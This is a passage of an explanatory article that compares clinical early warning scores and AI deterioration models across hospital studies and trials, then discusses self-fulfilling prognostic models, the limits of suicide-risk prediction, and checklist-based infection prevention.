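| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.4 (1 point) |
| Alertness | Alert | | | Not fully alert | Alert (0 points) |

The total is 6. No single reading is alarming, and a busy nurse could explain each one away, but a total of 5 or more requires an urgent review. At 7 or more, the ward calls an emergency team. If this patient later needed extra oxygen to stay at 95%, the total would rise to 8 even if no other reading changed.

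A later version, NEWS2, also gives three points for new confusion and has a separate oxygen scale for patients whose blood holds too much carbon dioxide. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* explains that NEWS2 came from expert opinion rather than from fitting a model. The score leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and it produces many false positives.

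The quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA), a warning score for sepsis, is simpler still. It gives one point each for 22 or more breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. A score of 2 or more is positive. The example patient scores only 1, for breathing. If the blood pressure fell from 104 to 98, qSOFA would reach 2 and NEWS would reach 7, so both would trigger an alert at the same time.

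Both scores use only the current readings. A patient whose pulse has been 105 for years because of an irregular heartbeat gets a NEWS point at every check, the same as a patient whose pulse has risen to 105 from 70 yesterday.

### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores using records from 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, in the northeastern United States. In 16,693 of those stays (4.6%), the patient died on the ward or was moved to intensive care. Three of the scores are commercial AI tools: eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index. The other three add up points: NEWS, NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS).

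To compare false alarms fairly, the researchers matched every tool's thresholds to those of NEWS. For a moderate alarm, they set each tool to about the same sensitivity as a NEWS of 5 (roughly 50%). For a high alarm, they matched the specificity of a NEWS of 7 (98.5%). An alarm counted as correct if the patient died or went to intensive care within 24 hours.

| Tool | Type | AUROC | Positive predictive value, moderate alarm | Positive predictive value, high alarm | Median warning, high alarm |
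|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

The best tool used AI, and its lead over NEWS was about three times as large as the lead NEWS had over the Epic index. But NEWS, which a nurse can calculate on paper, had a higher AUROC than the Epic index at all seven hospitals. The gap ranged from 0.012 to 0.057 and was widest at the hospital with the oldest patients. The Epic index is the most widely available AI tool of its kind, and its maker's record system covered 48% of US acute-care hospital beds in 2022.

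The large differences in warning time in the table mostly reflect how many cases each tool missed, because Edelson and colleagues counted a missed case as zero hours of warning. At the high alarm, the Rothman Index missed more than half of all deteriorations, so its median warning time was zero. At the moderate alarm, NEWS and the Epic index caught similar numbers of deteriorations, and both had a median of 31 hours.

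The number of patients flagged matters more to ward staff. These figures count each stay once, however many alarms it produced.

| Tool | Stays flagged, moderate alarm | Deteriorations caught | Stays flagged, high alarm | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 73,761 | 83.8% | 46,682 | 76.1% |
| NEWS | 115,301 | 84.2% | 51,491 | 67.3% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 121,471 | 82.0% | 37,996 | 53.7% |

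At the moderate alarm, eCART flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations. Over the 56 months of records, that is about 24 fewer patients a day across the seven hospitals, or three or four at each. At the high alarm, the Epic index flagged the fewest patients of the three but missed nearly half of the deteriorations.

### Why one AI tool won and another lost

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes the Epic index as an ordinal logistic regression on 31 measurements. An ordinal regression predicts ordered categories instead of a yes or no, but it still relies on a weighted sum. NEWS is also a weighted sum, though experts chose its weights, while the Epic index's weights came from data. As with the liver and readmission scores, crude weights on well-chosen measurements were hard to improve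 on.

eCART works differently. It builds decision trees one after another, and it uses dozens of additional inputs, including trends. Edelson and colleagues point out that two of its most important inputs are the fastest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other five scores use. This lets it distinguish a patient who has just become ill from one whose readings are always abnormal. Its most heavily weighted input is the need for extra oxygen, which NEWS includes but MEWS and the Rothman Index leave out.

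Some of eCART's advantage comes from using more information rather than from machine learning. The study did not include a points score that used the worst readings of the past day, so we don't know how much of eCART's lead such a score could recover. A nurse could look up those readings, but doing so for every patient at every check would take longer than it takes a computer.

Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and both Edelson and Churpek reported a patent on eCART that earns royalties. These interests are a reason to want an independent test of eCART's lead, and they also bear on the Epic result because Epic's index competes with eCART. The ranking of NEWS above the Epic index is less settled than it looks in the table, since the index appeared to beat NEWS in studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. Those studies defined deterioration differently.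 Vanderbilt's definition included calls to a rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come to the ward when a patient is getting worse. Edelson and colleagues suggest that this could have favoured the index if staff were looking at it when they decided whether to call.

The Yale comparison may have had the opposite problem. Clinicians there could see the Epic and Rothman scores during care, while the researchers calculated eCART and the points scores afterwards. If a nurse acts on an Epic alarm and the patient recovers on the ward, the alarm counts as false. Results were similar whether or not hospitals sent alerts to staff phones, so a large distortion is less likely.

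Other studies also show that a fitted model can beat a points score. *MultiCardioNet* summarises a review by Linnen and colleagues of six studies in which statistical and machine learning models had an average AUROC of 0.80, against 0.73 for points scores. Staff had to assess 4.9 patients for each true case with the models, compared with 7.1 with points scores. Better models could widen this gap. The Epic index's weaker performance, however, is a finding about one product from 2019 to 2023, and Epic could reverse it by building a better one.

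### Epic's sepsis model in live care

Sepsis alerts have a worse record. The first Epic Sepsis Model did much worse in outside tests than in Epic's own, although the second version did better than the first. Those tests did not measure what happens when staff can see the model's predictions.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study of one American health system, compared 86,884 stays before clinicians could see Epic's model with 14,254 stays afterwards. The researchers trained a separate model on the earlier patients to estimate how the later patients would have fared without the alerts. This model predicted that 1.82% would die, and 1.21% did. Staff gave antibiotics in 43.5% of stays, against a predicted 47.0%.

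If the alerts caused the whole difference, they prevented a third of all hospital deaths, a total that includes deaths from strokes, cancer and heart attacks. That is hard to believe of a sepsis alert. Timing is another possible explanation. The earlier period ran from June 2023 to August 2024 and included a full winter, while the later one ran only from late August to late December. The share of patients with sepsis also fell, so the later patients may have been healthier on arrival, or doctors may have been recording sepsis differently. The antibiotic results are encouraging, because critics expect sepsis alerts to increase prescribing, but the study cannot establish that the model saved lives.

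### A three-point rule in the SCREEN trial

Randomisation deals with this problem better. In the SCREEN trial, which Critical Care Reviews describes in detail, Arabi and colleagues tested a qSOFA alert on 60,055 admissions to 43 wards in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The computer checked every patient for two or more qSOFA signs within 12 hours. The alert appeared on nurses' and doctors' screens on some wards and stayed hidden on the others. According to NEJM Clinician, staff were also trained to respond, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge each alert and document what they did.

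The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts with the alert hidden and switches it on at a randomly chosen time. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the new system, but most patients with a visible alert arrive later in the trial than most patients without one.

That explains the trial's odd result. In the raw figures, 3.2% of patients on wards with a visible alert died in hospital within 90 days, and 3.1% of the others did. After adjusting for time and for differences between wards, the researchers found that the alert reduced the risk of death by 15% (relative risk 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.77 to 0.93). An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the alert always cuts deaths by 15%, but a pandemic raises everyone's risk in the later months:

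| | Deaths in early months | Deaths in later months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden alert | 500 of 20,000 (2.5%) | 410 of 10,000 (4.1%) | 910 of 30,000 |
| Visible alert | 213 of 10,000 (2.1%) | 697 of 20,000 (3.5%) | 910 of 30,000 |

The totals are equal because the visible alert covered more patients in the dangerous months. Something like this probably happened in SCREEN, where 11.8% of patients on wards with a visible alert had a COVID-19 diagnosis on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the whole estimated benefit depends on the statistical model estimating the rise in background risk correctly, when that risk was changing quickly.

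The treatments patients received after an alert provide another check on the estimate. The trial's figure of one death prevented for every 206 patients screened implies about 140 fewer deaths. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see it, compared with 6.8% when they could not, a difference of roughly 330 patients. New antibiotics during the stay rose from 72.2% to 80.8%, or about 370 additional patients. These extra treatments would have to be remarkably effective to prevent 140 deaths. The alert may also have helped in ways the figures do not capture, such as by leading nurses to check on patients more often. If neither explanation holds, the adjusted estimate is too high.

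Patients on wards with a visible alert were also more likely to start dialysis (4.5% against 3.6%) and to catch *Clostridioides difficile* (0.6% against 0.5%), a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest rose from 0.6% to 1.0%, and all three increases remained after adjustment. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* cautions that the calls may not reflect a real rise in cardiac arrests. But fewer patients on these wards needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria.

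SCREEN compared a three-input rule with no visible alert, not with AI. It gives some support to the idea that such a rule can save lives when trained staff respond to it. Finding out whether a more accurate trigger would have saved more lives, or caused less harm through fewer false alarms, would take a different trial.

### A model that reads nurses' behaviour

The CONCERN system has the strongest trial evidence for AI on wards. It is based on the observation that experienced nurses often sense trouble before the vital signs change. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and at unusual hours, and writes more notes than the rules require. CONCERN uses machine learning to find these patterns in the record, and every hour it shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon.

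*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) covered 60,893 stays in 74 hospital units across two American health systems. The researchers randomly assigned each unit to show the icon or not, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help. NEJM Clinician gives the death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with the icon. The average stay was 6.6 days with the icon and 7.2 without it, but unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%.

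Rossetti and colleagues recorded only the first bad event in each stay, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. A system that sends more people to intensive care will therefore appear to prevent some deaths that it only moves into the transfer count. The published numbers limit how large this effect could be. At the other units' rates, the units with the icon would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had later died, that would explain less than half of the difference of 133 deaths.

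By chance, the group with the icon also had fewer intensive care units (9 of 37, compared with 12 of 37 in the group without it), and more patients die in intensive care. The researchers adjusted for this, so the 36% figure is more reliable than the raw death rates. An effect of that size from a coloured icon is still surprising, and the result would be more convincing if another team repeated it in other hospitals.

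CONCERN is also an unusual case when comparing AI with human judgement, because the model's main input is what nurses do. Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. The AI shows a nurse's worry to doctors who might otherwise wait for the patient's blood pressure to fall. A hospital could try to do this more simply by asking nurses to record how worried they are about each patient, but the trial did not compare the two approaches. The model might also have less data to use in a hospital where overworked nurses had no time for extra checks.

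Other researchers have looked for new information in bedside monitors. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*. Their 2021 protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, describes a display for heart wards that combines continuous monitor readings with statistical models to show the risk of an imminent emergency. NEWS relies on measurements that nurses write down every few hours, so it cannot use continuous readings. As with CONCERN, the AI may help because it has information the simple score lacks.

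### One index, three ways of responding

Three hospital systems used the Epic Deterioration Index but responded to it differently, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of the index from the effect of what staff did with it.

At the University of Minnesota, staff on one 30-bed unit saw alerts as coloured icons in the patient list, and the hospital expected the nurse in charge to assess anyone with an alert. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) compared 156 high-risk patients before the change with 145 afterwards and found no significant difference in the speed of treatment, deaths or length of stay. Nurses acknowledged 18.6% of the alerts. Better-designed alerts might not have helped much, because clinicians had typically acted six to eight hours before the alert, both before and after the change.

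At Stanford Hospital, when a patient's score reached 65, an alert prompted the nurse and doctor to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compared patients whose highest score was just below 65 with those just above it. These patients are nearly identical except that only those above the threshold set off the alert, so the comparison works somewhat like random assignment. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response team, go to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest, although the plausible range ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points. The death rate barely differed, but the study was too small to rule out an important change in either direction.

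The largest of the three studies comes from New Jersey, where the RWJBarnabas hospital system sent alerts directly to rapid response teams' phones. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a score above 60 triggered an alert unless the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care or had set off another alert in the past six hours. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Their death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the direct alerts began. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, without a significant rise in transfers to intensive care.

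Pennic writes that the study "proved" the alerts drove the fall in deaths, which is too strong a claim for a before-and-after comparison. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for differences between the patients. Unrecorded differences could account for more of the fall. The mix of patients counted as high-risk may also have changed. If staff began to measure vital signs more often, patients with brief, mild dips would have had more chances to score above 60, and adding them to the high-risk group would lower its death rate even if care did not improve.

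Stanford treated a fall in rapid response calls as a success, while New Jersey treated a rise as a sign that the system was working. Each interpretation makes sense in its own setting, since meeting early may help a team prevent an emergency, and calling the emergency team sooner may save a life. A change in the number of calls is therefore not evidence of benefit by itself. Deaths are a better measure, and only New Jersey reported a clear fall in them.

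### How much the response contributes

Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the New Jersey study, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The hospitals had also trained their staff, piloted the alerts at one site and monitored how the system performed. Any of these could have reduced deaths, and the same response team could have answered alerts from NEWS.

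Older trials show that accurate alerts can fail to improve patients' outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of patients with an alert died, against 1.2% of those without one, so the algorithm was clearly identifying people in danger. But alerting a nurse did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. Alerting a specialist team doesn't guarantee success either. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested this for half of 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, and 17.8% of them went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of the rest. That trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but it is a reason not to assume that New Jersey's results came simply from alerting the right people.

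Some studies make responding to an alert look more effective than it is. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 ward patients with AI alerts. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours and in 2.07% of the others. But staff decided whom to reassess, and a patient whose heart stopped 20 minutes after the alert may have been counted among the others because there was no time to respond. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) plan to avoid these problems in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* by randomising when hospitals introduce a similar alert.

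Reviews find that better processes do not reliably lead to better outcomes, whether staff use simple scores or AI. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a 2026 overview of reviews, concludes that response systems built on warning scores bring at best small and inconsistent reductions in deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive care admissions. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. Eight trials improved some aspect of care, such as how early staff recognised a problem, but only two reported fewer deaths. Both of those trials tested predictive models, so the evidence for AI is mixed.

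A rough calculation from the Yale figures suggests that responding to more alarms could save more lives than adopting a better algorithm. Suppose that when staff respond to high alarms, they save one in every 20 patients whose deterioration the tool caught. NEWS caught 11,238 deteriorations at that threshold, so staff who responded to every alarm would save 562 people. eCART caught 12,711, so they would save 636. If staff answered only half of the NEWS alarms, they would save 281. On these assumptions, a hospital that ignores half of its NEWS alarms would save 281 more people by answering them all, nearly four times the 74 more that a hospital already answering every alarm would save by switching to eCART.

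The one-in-20 figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that staff would have noticed none of these patients unaided, which Minnesota's experience contradicts. It also treats the algorithm and the staff's response as independent, although each affects the other. Staff ignore tools that are usually wrong, and at the moderate alarm eCART would flag 36% fewer patients than NEWS, so nurses might answer a larger share of alarms simply because there are fewer of them. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give every ward the same team and instructions and randomise only whether NEWS or an AI tool triggers the call, which none of the ward trials described here did.

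## Predictions with no useful response, and remedies that need no prediction

A nurse can respond to a ward alert by checking on the patient, but many other medical predictions have no obvious next step. A model may correctly estimate that someone is likely to attempt suicide or die within a year, and the doctor may still have nothing to offer beyond the care the patient was already getting. For other problems, staff already know the right action and it suits nearly every patient, but they often skip it when they are busy. Predicting which patients need it adds little.

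### From a prediction to a benefit

A prediction helps a patient only if four things are true:

1. The flag comes early enough and tells staff something they did not already know.
2. Someone is free to act on it.
3. The action works.
4. The action works in the kind of patient the model flags.

The number of bad outcomes prevented is a product of these steps:

Outcomes prevented = outcomes expected without the tool × share flagged in time × share of those whom staff reach × share of those whom the action saves

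Suppose 200 patients would otherwise die, a model flags 60% of them in time, staff reach half of those, and the treatment saves one in ten of the patients reached. That prevents 6 deaths. A perfect model would raise the figure to 10, while a treatment that saved three in ten would raise it to 18 with the original model. Better AI mostly improves the flagging of patients, so it helps least where there is no good treatment.

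The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Trials usually report a treatment's average effect, but the patients a model ranks highest differ from the average patient.

### Why high risk differs from high benefit

Doctors often give priority to the patients at highest risk. What a patient gains from treatment, though, is the difference between the risk without it and the risk with it. In this invented example, the sicker group gains less:

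| Group | Risk of death untreated | Risk of death treated | Deaths prevented per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | 60% | 59% | 1 |
| Early disease | 15% | 9% | 6 |

A model that predicted death perfectly would send the treatment to the wrong group.

Risk is a better guide when a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks lowers a 20% risk by five percentage points and a 4% risk by one. Doctors prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, largely according to risk. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* modelled choosing people in China by their predicted benefit instead. To prevent one cardiovascular event, doctors would have to treat 33 people with a high risk but not a high benefit, compared with 26 people with a high benefit but not a high risk.

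In the model, the benefit rule prevented 3.57 million events, against 2.16 million for the risk rule, but it treated 96.3 million people instead of 50.3 million. The extra treatment prevented one event for about every 33 additional people, compared with one for every 23 people treated under the risk rule. Choosing by risk is therefore a reasonable shortcut for statins.

The differences can be larger for other treatments. *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment* used data from two large trials to predict how much each patient would benefit from a lower blood pressure target. In one of the trials, among the third of patients with the highest predicted benefit, treating 24 people for five years prevented one cardiovascular event or death. In the middle third, 76 people had to be treated to prevent one, and the lowest third had no clear benefit. Among the third with the highest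 predicted harm, one in 27 had a serious adverse event because of the treatment. A doctor would want to know a patient's predicted benefit and predicted harm, both of which differ from the patient's risk of a heart attack.

Machine learning may be useful for identifying which patients benefit most from a treatment. *The High-benefit Approach* describes applying causal forests, a method that looks for combinations of characteristics that go with a larger treatment effect, to data from a randomised trial. Most risk models do not have randomised trial data to learn from.

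Most risk models learn from the records of patients whom doctors had treated, so they predict risk "under current care", as *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) puts it. The paper describes a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home would have removed that care.

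QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a similar weakness. Its developers did not account for patients who started statins during follow-up, so a person's score may be low partly because similar people went on to take statins.

Adding the treatment to the model as another variable does not solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a New Zealand model that estimates a 75-year-old female smoker's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 15% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 11% if she does not. The difference probably arises because doctors prescribe the drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out. A more powerful algorithm trained on the same records would reproduce these patterns more exactly, so higher accuracy would not make its advice safer.

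### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model can also cause the outcome it predicts. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its unpleasant side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the longest expected survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital no longer treats the patients who would benefit more.

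With invented numbers, the result looks like this:

| | Alive at six months when everyone is treated | Alive at six months under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When a model has only two risk levels, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Under the old policy, 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast-growing tumours (62.5%) and 70 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing ones (58.3%), which gives an AUROC of 0.60. Under the new rule, 20 more patients die, but both figures rise to 70 out of 100, so the AUROC rises to 0.70 and the model appears to perform better.

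Conversely, a model's AUROC can fall because doctors use its predictions to help patients. Suppose a model estimates a 40% risk of a heart attack for each of 100 people and a 10% risk for each of another 100, and doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 50 to 30, but the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the drug has made the two groups' risks more similar. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would keep the harmful radiotherapy rule and drop the useful heart attack model.

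A calibration check would have given a warning in the radiotherapy case, because the model predicted that 50% of the second group would survive and only 30% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model remains well calibrated after a hospital starts to use it, either treatment did not change or the change made no difference, so the model is no use for that decision. Retraining the model on the newer records would hide the damage, because it would then predict 30% survival, which matches those records exactly, and nothing in its results would show that half of these patients used to live for six months.

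The proof covers a simplified case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations, harmful models of this kind also appeared when treatment effects were moderate. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is one real rule of the same form. Doctors use it partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment they expect to be futile. The score's accuracy cannot show whether it harms anyone, because that depends on how those patients would have responded to the treatment.

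Intensive care doctors face the same problem after a cardiac arrest. If tests suggest that a comatose patient will not recover, the team may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies whether or not the tests were right. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* avoided this problem by studying 101 patients at eight German hospitals who stayed on life support for at least the first four weeks. Of these, 33 avoided a poor outcome at 12 months, and none of the 33 had shown two or more bad signs in the first 14 days. That supports relying on a combination of signs, but with only 33 patients the true error rate could still be several per cent.

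Hospitals can rarely study predictions this way, because it means continuing treatment that doctors believe is futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly assigning clinicians to have access to a model or not, then comparing their patients' outcomes.

### How well models predict suicide

Suicide is a natural target for prediction because many people who die by suicide have seen a doctor in the previous year, and health systems hold millions of records a model could learn from. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

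In studies that followed patients over time, machine learning models for predicting suicide had an AUROC of 0.69, a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. Their positive predictive value was 6%, so 94 of every 100 people flagged did not die by suicide during the study. For self-harm, the positive predictive value was 17%. Many guidelines advise against using paper questionnaires to assess risk because they predict poorly, and the machine learning models are only about as accurate.

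The base rate accounts for much of the difficulty. The table shows how a model would perform if it flagged people who go on to have the outcome ten times as often as people who do not, which is about the best pooled result for any outcome.

| Outcome and population | Share with the outcome within a year | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 4.8% |
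| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric ward | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% |

The bottom rows are less useful than they look because they cover a whole year, and a doctor discharging a patient mainly needs to know about the next few days or weeks. Only 2.1% of patients harm themselves in the first four weeks after leaving a psychiatric ward, so even a model twice as discriminating as the one in the table would be right about only 30% of the patients it flagged over that period.

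Some published models seem to do far better because of how researchers chose the patients. One study in the review compared nearly equal numbers of children who had and had not harmed themselves, and reported a positive predictive value of 90%. If the model kept its sensitivity and specificity in a population where 2.1% harm themselves, that value would be about 18%. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

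Better models could improve on these results. Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning*, report that XGBoost predicted suicide significantly better than logistic regression in data from Maryland. But if 2% of patients die by suicide, half of a model's flags will be correct only if it is about 50 times as likely to flag a patient who later dies by suicide as one who does not. Spittal and colleagues explain that this usually takes a specificity of at least 97%, and that most models then miss the majority of cases.

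The records may also lack the information that matters most, because no algorithm can find in them a suicidal crisis that began after they were written. NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, points out that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and that many people who act on them had no plan to do so even minutes earlier.

### British guidance against predicting suicide

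In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, told staff not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. The advice covers paper scales as well as AI. NICE also told staff not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. NHS England later extended this approach from people who have harmed themselves to all mental health care.

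Clinicians should talk with each patient about what makes suicidal feelings stronger or weaker, and agree on a written safety plan. The plan lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the patient's surroundings safer. The clinician and patient revise it as circumstances change. Everyone in care can have such a plan, whatever a model would predict.

To support its case, NHS England cites the finding that four of every five people who die by suicide while in contact with British mental health services had been assessed as low or no risk at their last contact. A low rating should therefore reassure no one, but the ratings may still carry information. If staff rated 95% of patients as low risk and 80% of the deaths occurred among them, the other 5% of patients would account for 20% of the deaths, and their risk would be nearly five times as high.

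*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) argues that NICE went further than its evidence allowed. NICE's review included just two studies, both comparing how well different kinds of staff predicted repeated self-harm. Neither tested whether using a tool changed patients' outcomes. The committee relied mainly on its members' experience and saw no need to recommend more research. NHS England then applied the advice to a much wider group without a new review.

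Seyedsalehi and Fazel also question the fear that hospitals will use low scores to deny people care. Clinicians without tools may deny care too, and nobody has measured which approach does it more often. Fazel has a stake because he helped to develop several of the Oxford suicide and self-harm models, but the criticism of the evidence review holds regardless. They do not want hospitals to adopt untested models, and they agree that research on whether the models help patients is scarce. An American trial under way in three health systems will compare suicide attempts with and without a model.

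Much of the remaining disagreement is about cost. Suppose 10,000 people leave hospital after treatment for self-harm and 2% would die by suicide within a year. A model with the pooled sensitivity and specificity would flag 580 people, including 90 of the 200 who would die. Suppose also, using two invented figures, that staff can reach 70% of the people they try to help and that follow-up care prevents one in five deaths among those reached.

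| | People offered care | Deaths prevented | People offered care per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those flagged | 580 | 13 | 46 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 28 | 357 |

Offering care to everyone saves more than twice as many lives as using the model to choose who gets it, though using the model saves more lives per person treated. A hospital can offer everyone a phone call or a safety plan, but when the care is intensive therapy with few places, someone has to choose who gets it, with or without a model.

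Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which using a risk test to choose people for cognitive behavioural therapy was cost-effective if the test had a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of at least 36%. The pooled models exceed that. But Spittal and colleagues object that more than half of the people who go on to die would still fall below the threshold and miss out on therapy. They also note that effective talking therapies do not depend on a high-risk label. Clinicians can allocate them by need, for example when a patient has a drinking problem that treatment could help.

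### A trial of suicide alerts

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the second link in the chain, whether staff act on a flag. At neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which did not routinely ask about suicide, a model estimated arriving patients' risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. For 596 visits with an estimated risk of at least 2%, the computer showed the clinician either a pop-up alert or a note in the patient summary.

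Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk at 42% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of visits with only the note. The records contained an assessment for 22% of the pop-up visits and 4% of the note-only visits. In the same clinics a year earlier, they contained one for 8% of all the visits the researchers compared. Interrupting clinicians clearly led to more assessments, although about half of the decisions to assess a patient left no documented assessment.

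The trial was too small to show whether this prevented suicide attempts, and both groups received some form of alert. Its follow-up also raises doubts about the model. The average estimated risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 20 suicide attempts across the 596 visits, but the records showed no attempts or suicidal thoughts. The model may have overestimated the risk in these clinics, or the hospital's records may have missed attempts that patients never reported or that other hospitals treated.

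More alerts also mean more work. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* supports using models alongside clinicians' assessments, but warns that the workload depends heavily on the alert threshold and that nobody knows how well the follow-up actions work. A clinic that spends an hour on each false alarm has less time for patients who have asked for help.

### When every patient needs the same thing

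A prediction is most valuable when treating everyone would be harmful, expensive or impossible, because it helps staff decide whom to leave out. When an action is cheap, safe and good for nearly every patient, staff don't have to make that choice, and the difficulty is making sure the action happens every time.

Infections from central venous catheters are a well-known example. These tubes run into a large vein, and bacteria can follow them into the blood. Intensive care units in Michigan adopted five steps to prevent this:

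- Wash hands.
- Use full sterile coverings when inserting the tube.
- Clean the skin with chlorhexidine.
- Avoid the groin where possible.
- Remove catheters that the patient no longer needs.

Staff used a checklist, and nurses could stop a doctor who missed a step. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported the results from 103 units in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006. The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

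The study had no control group, so infections might have been falling anyway. Results from a later English programme, Matching Michigan, give some support to this possibility. The programme introduced similar measures to groups of intensive care units at different times, and the average infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.5 per 1,000 catheter-days. But the decline did not speed up after staff were trained. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care also fell, which is hard to attribute to the programme.

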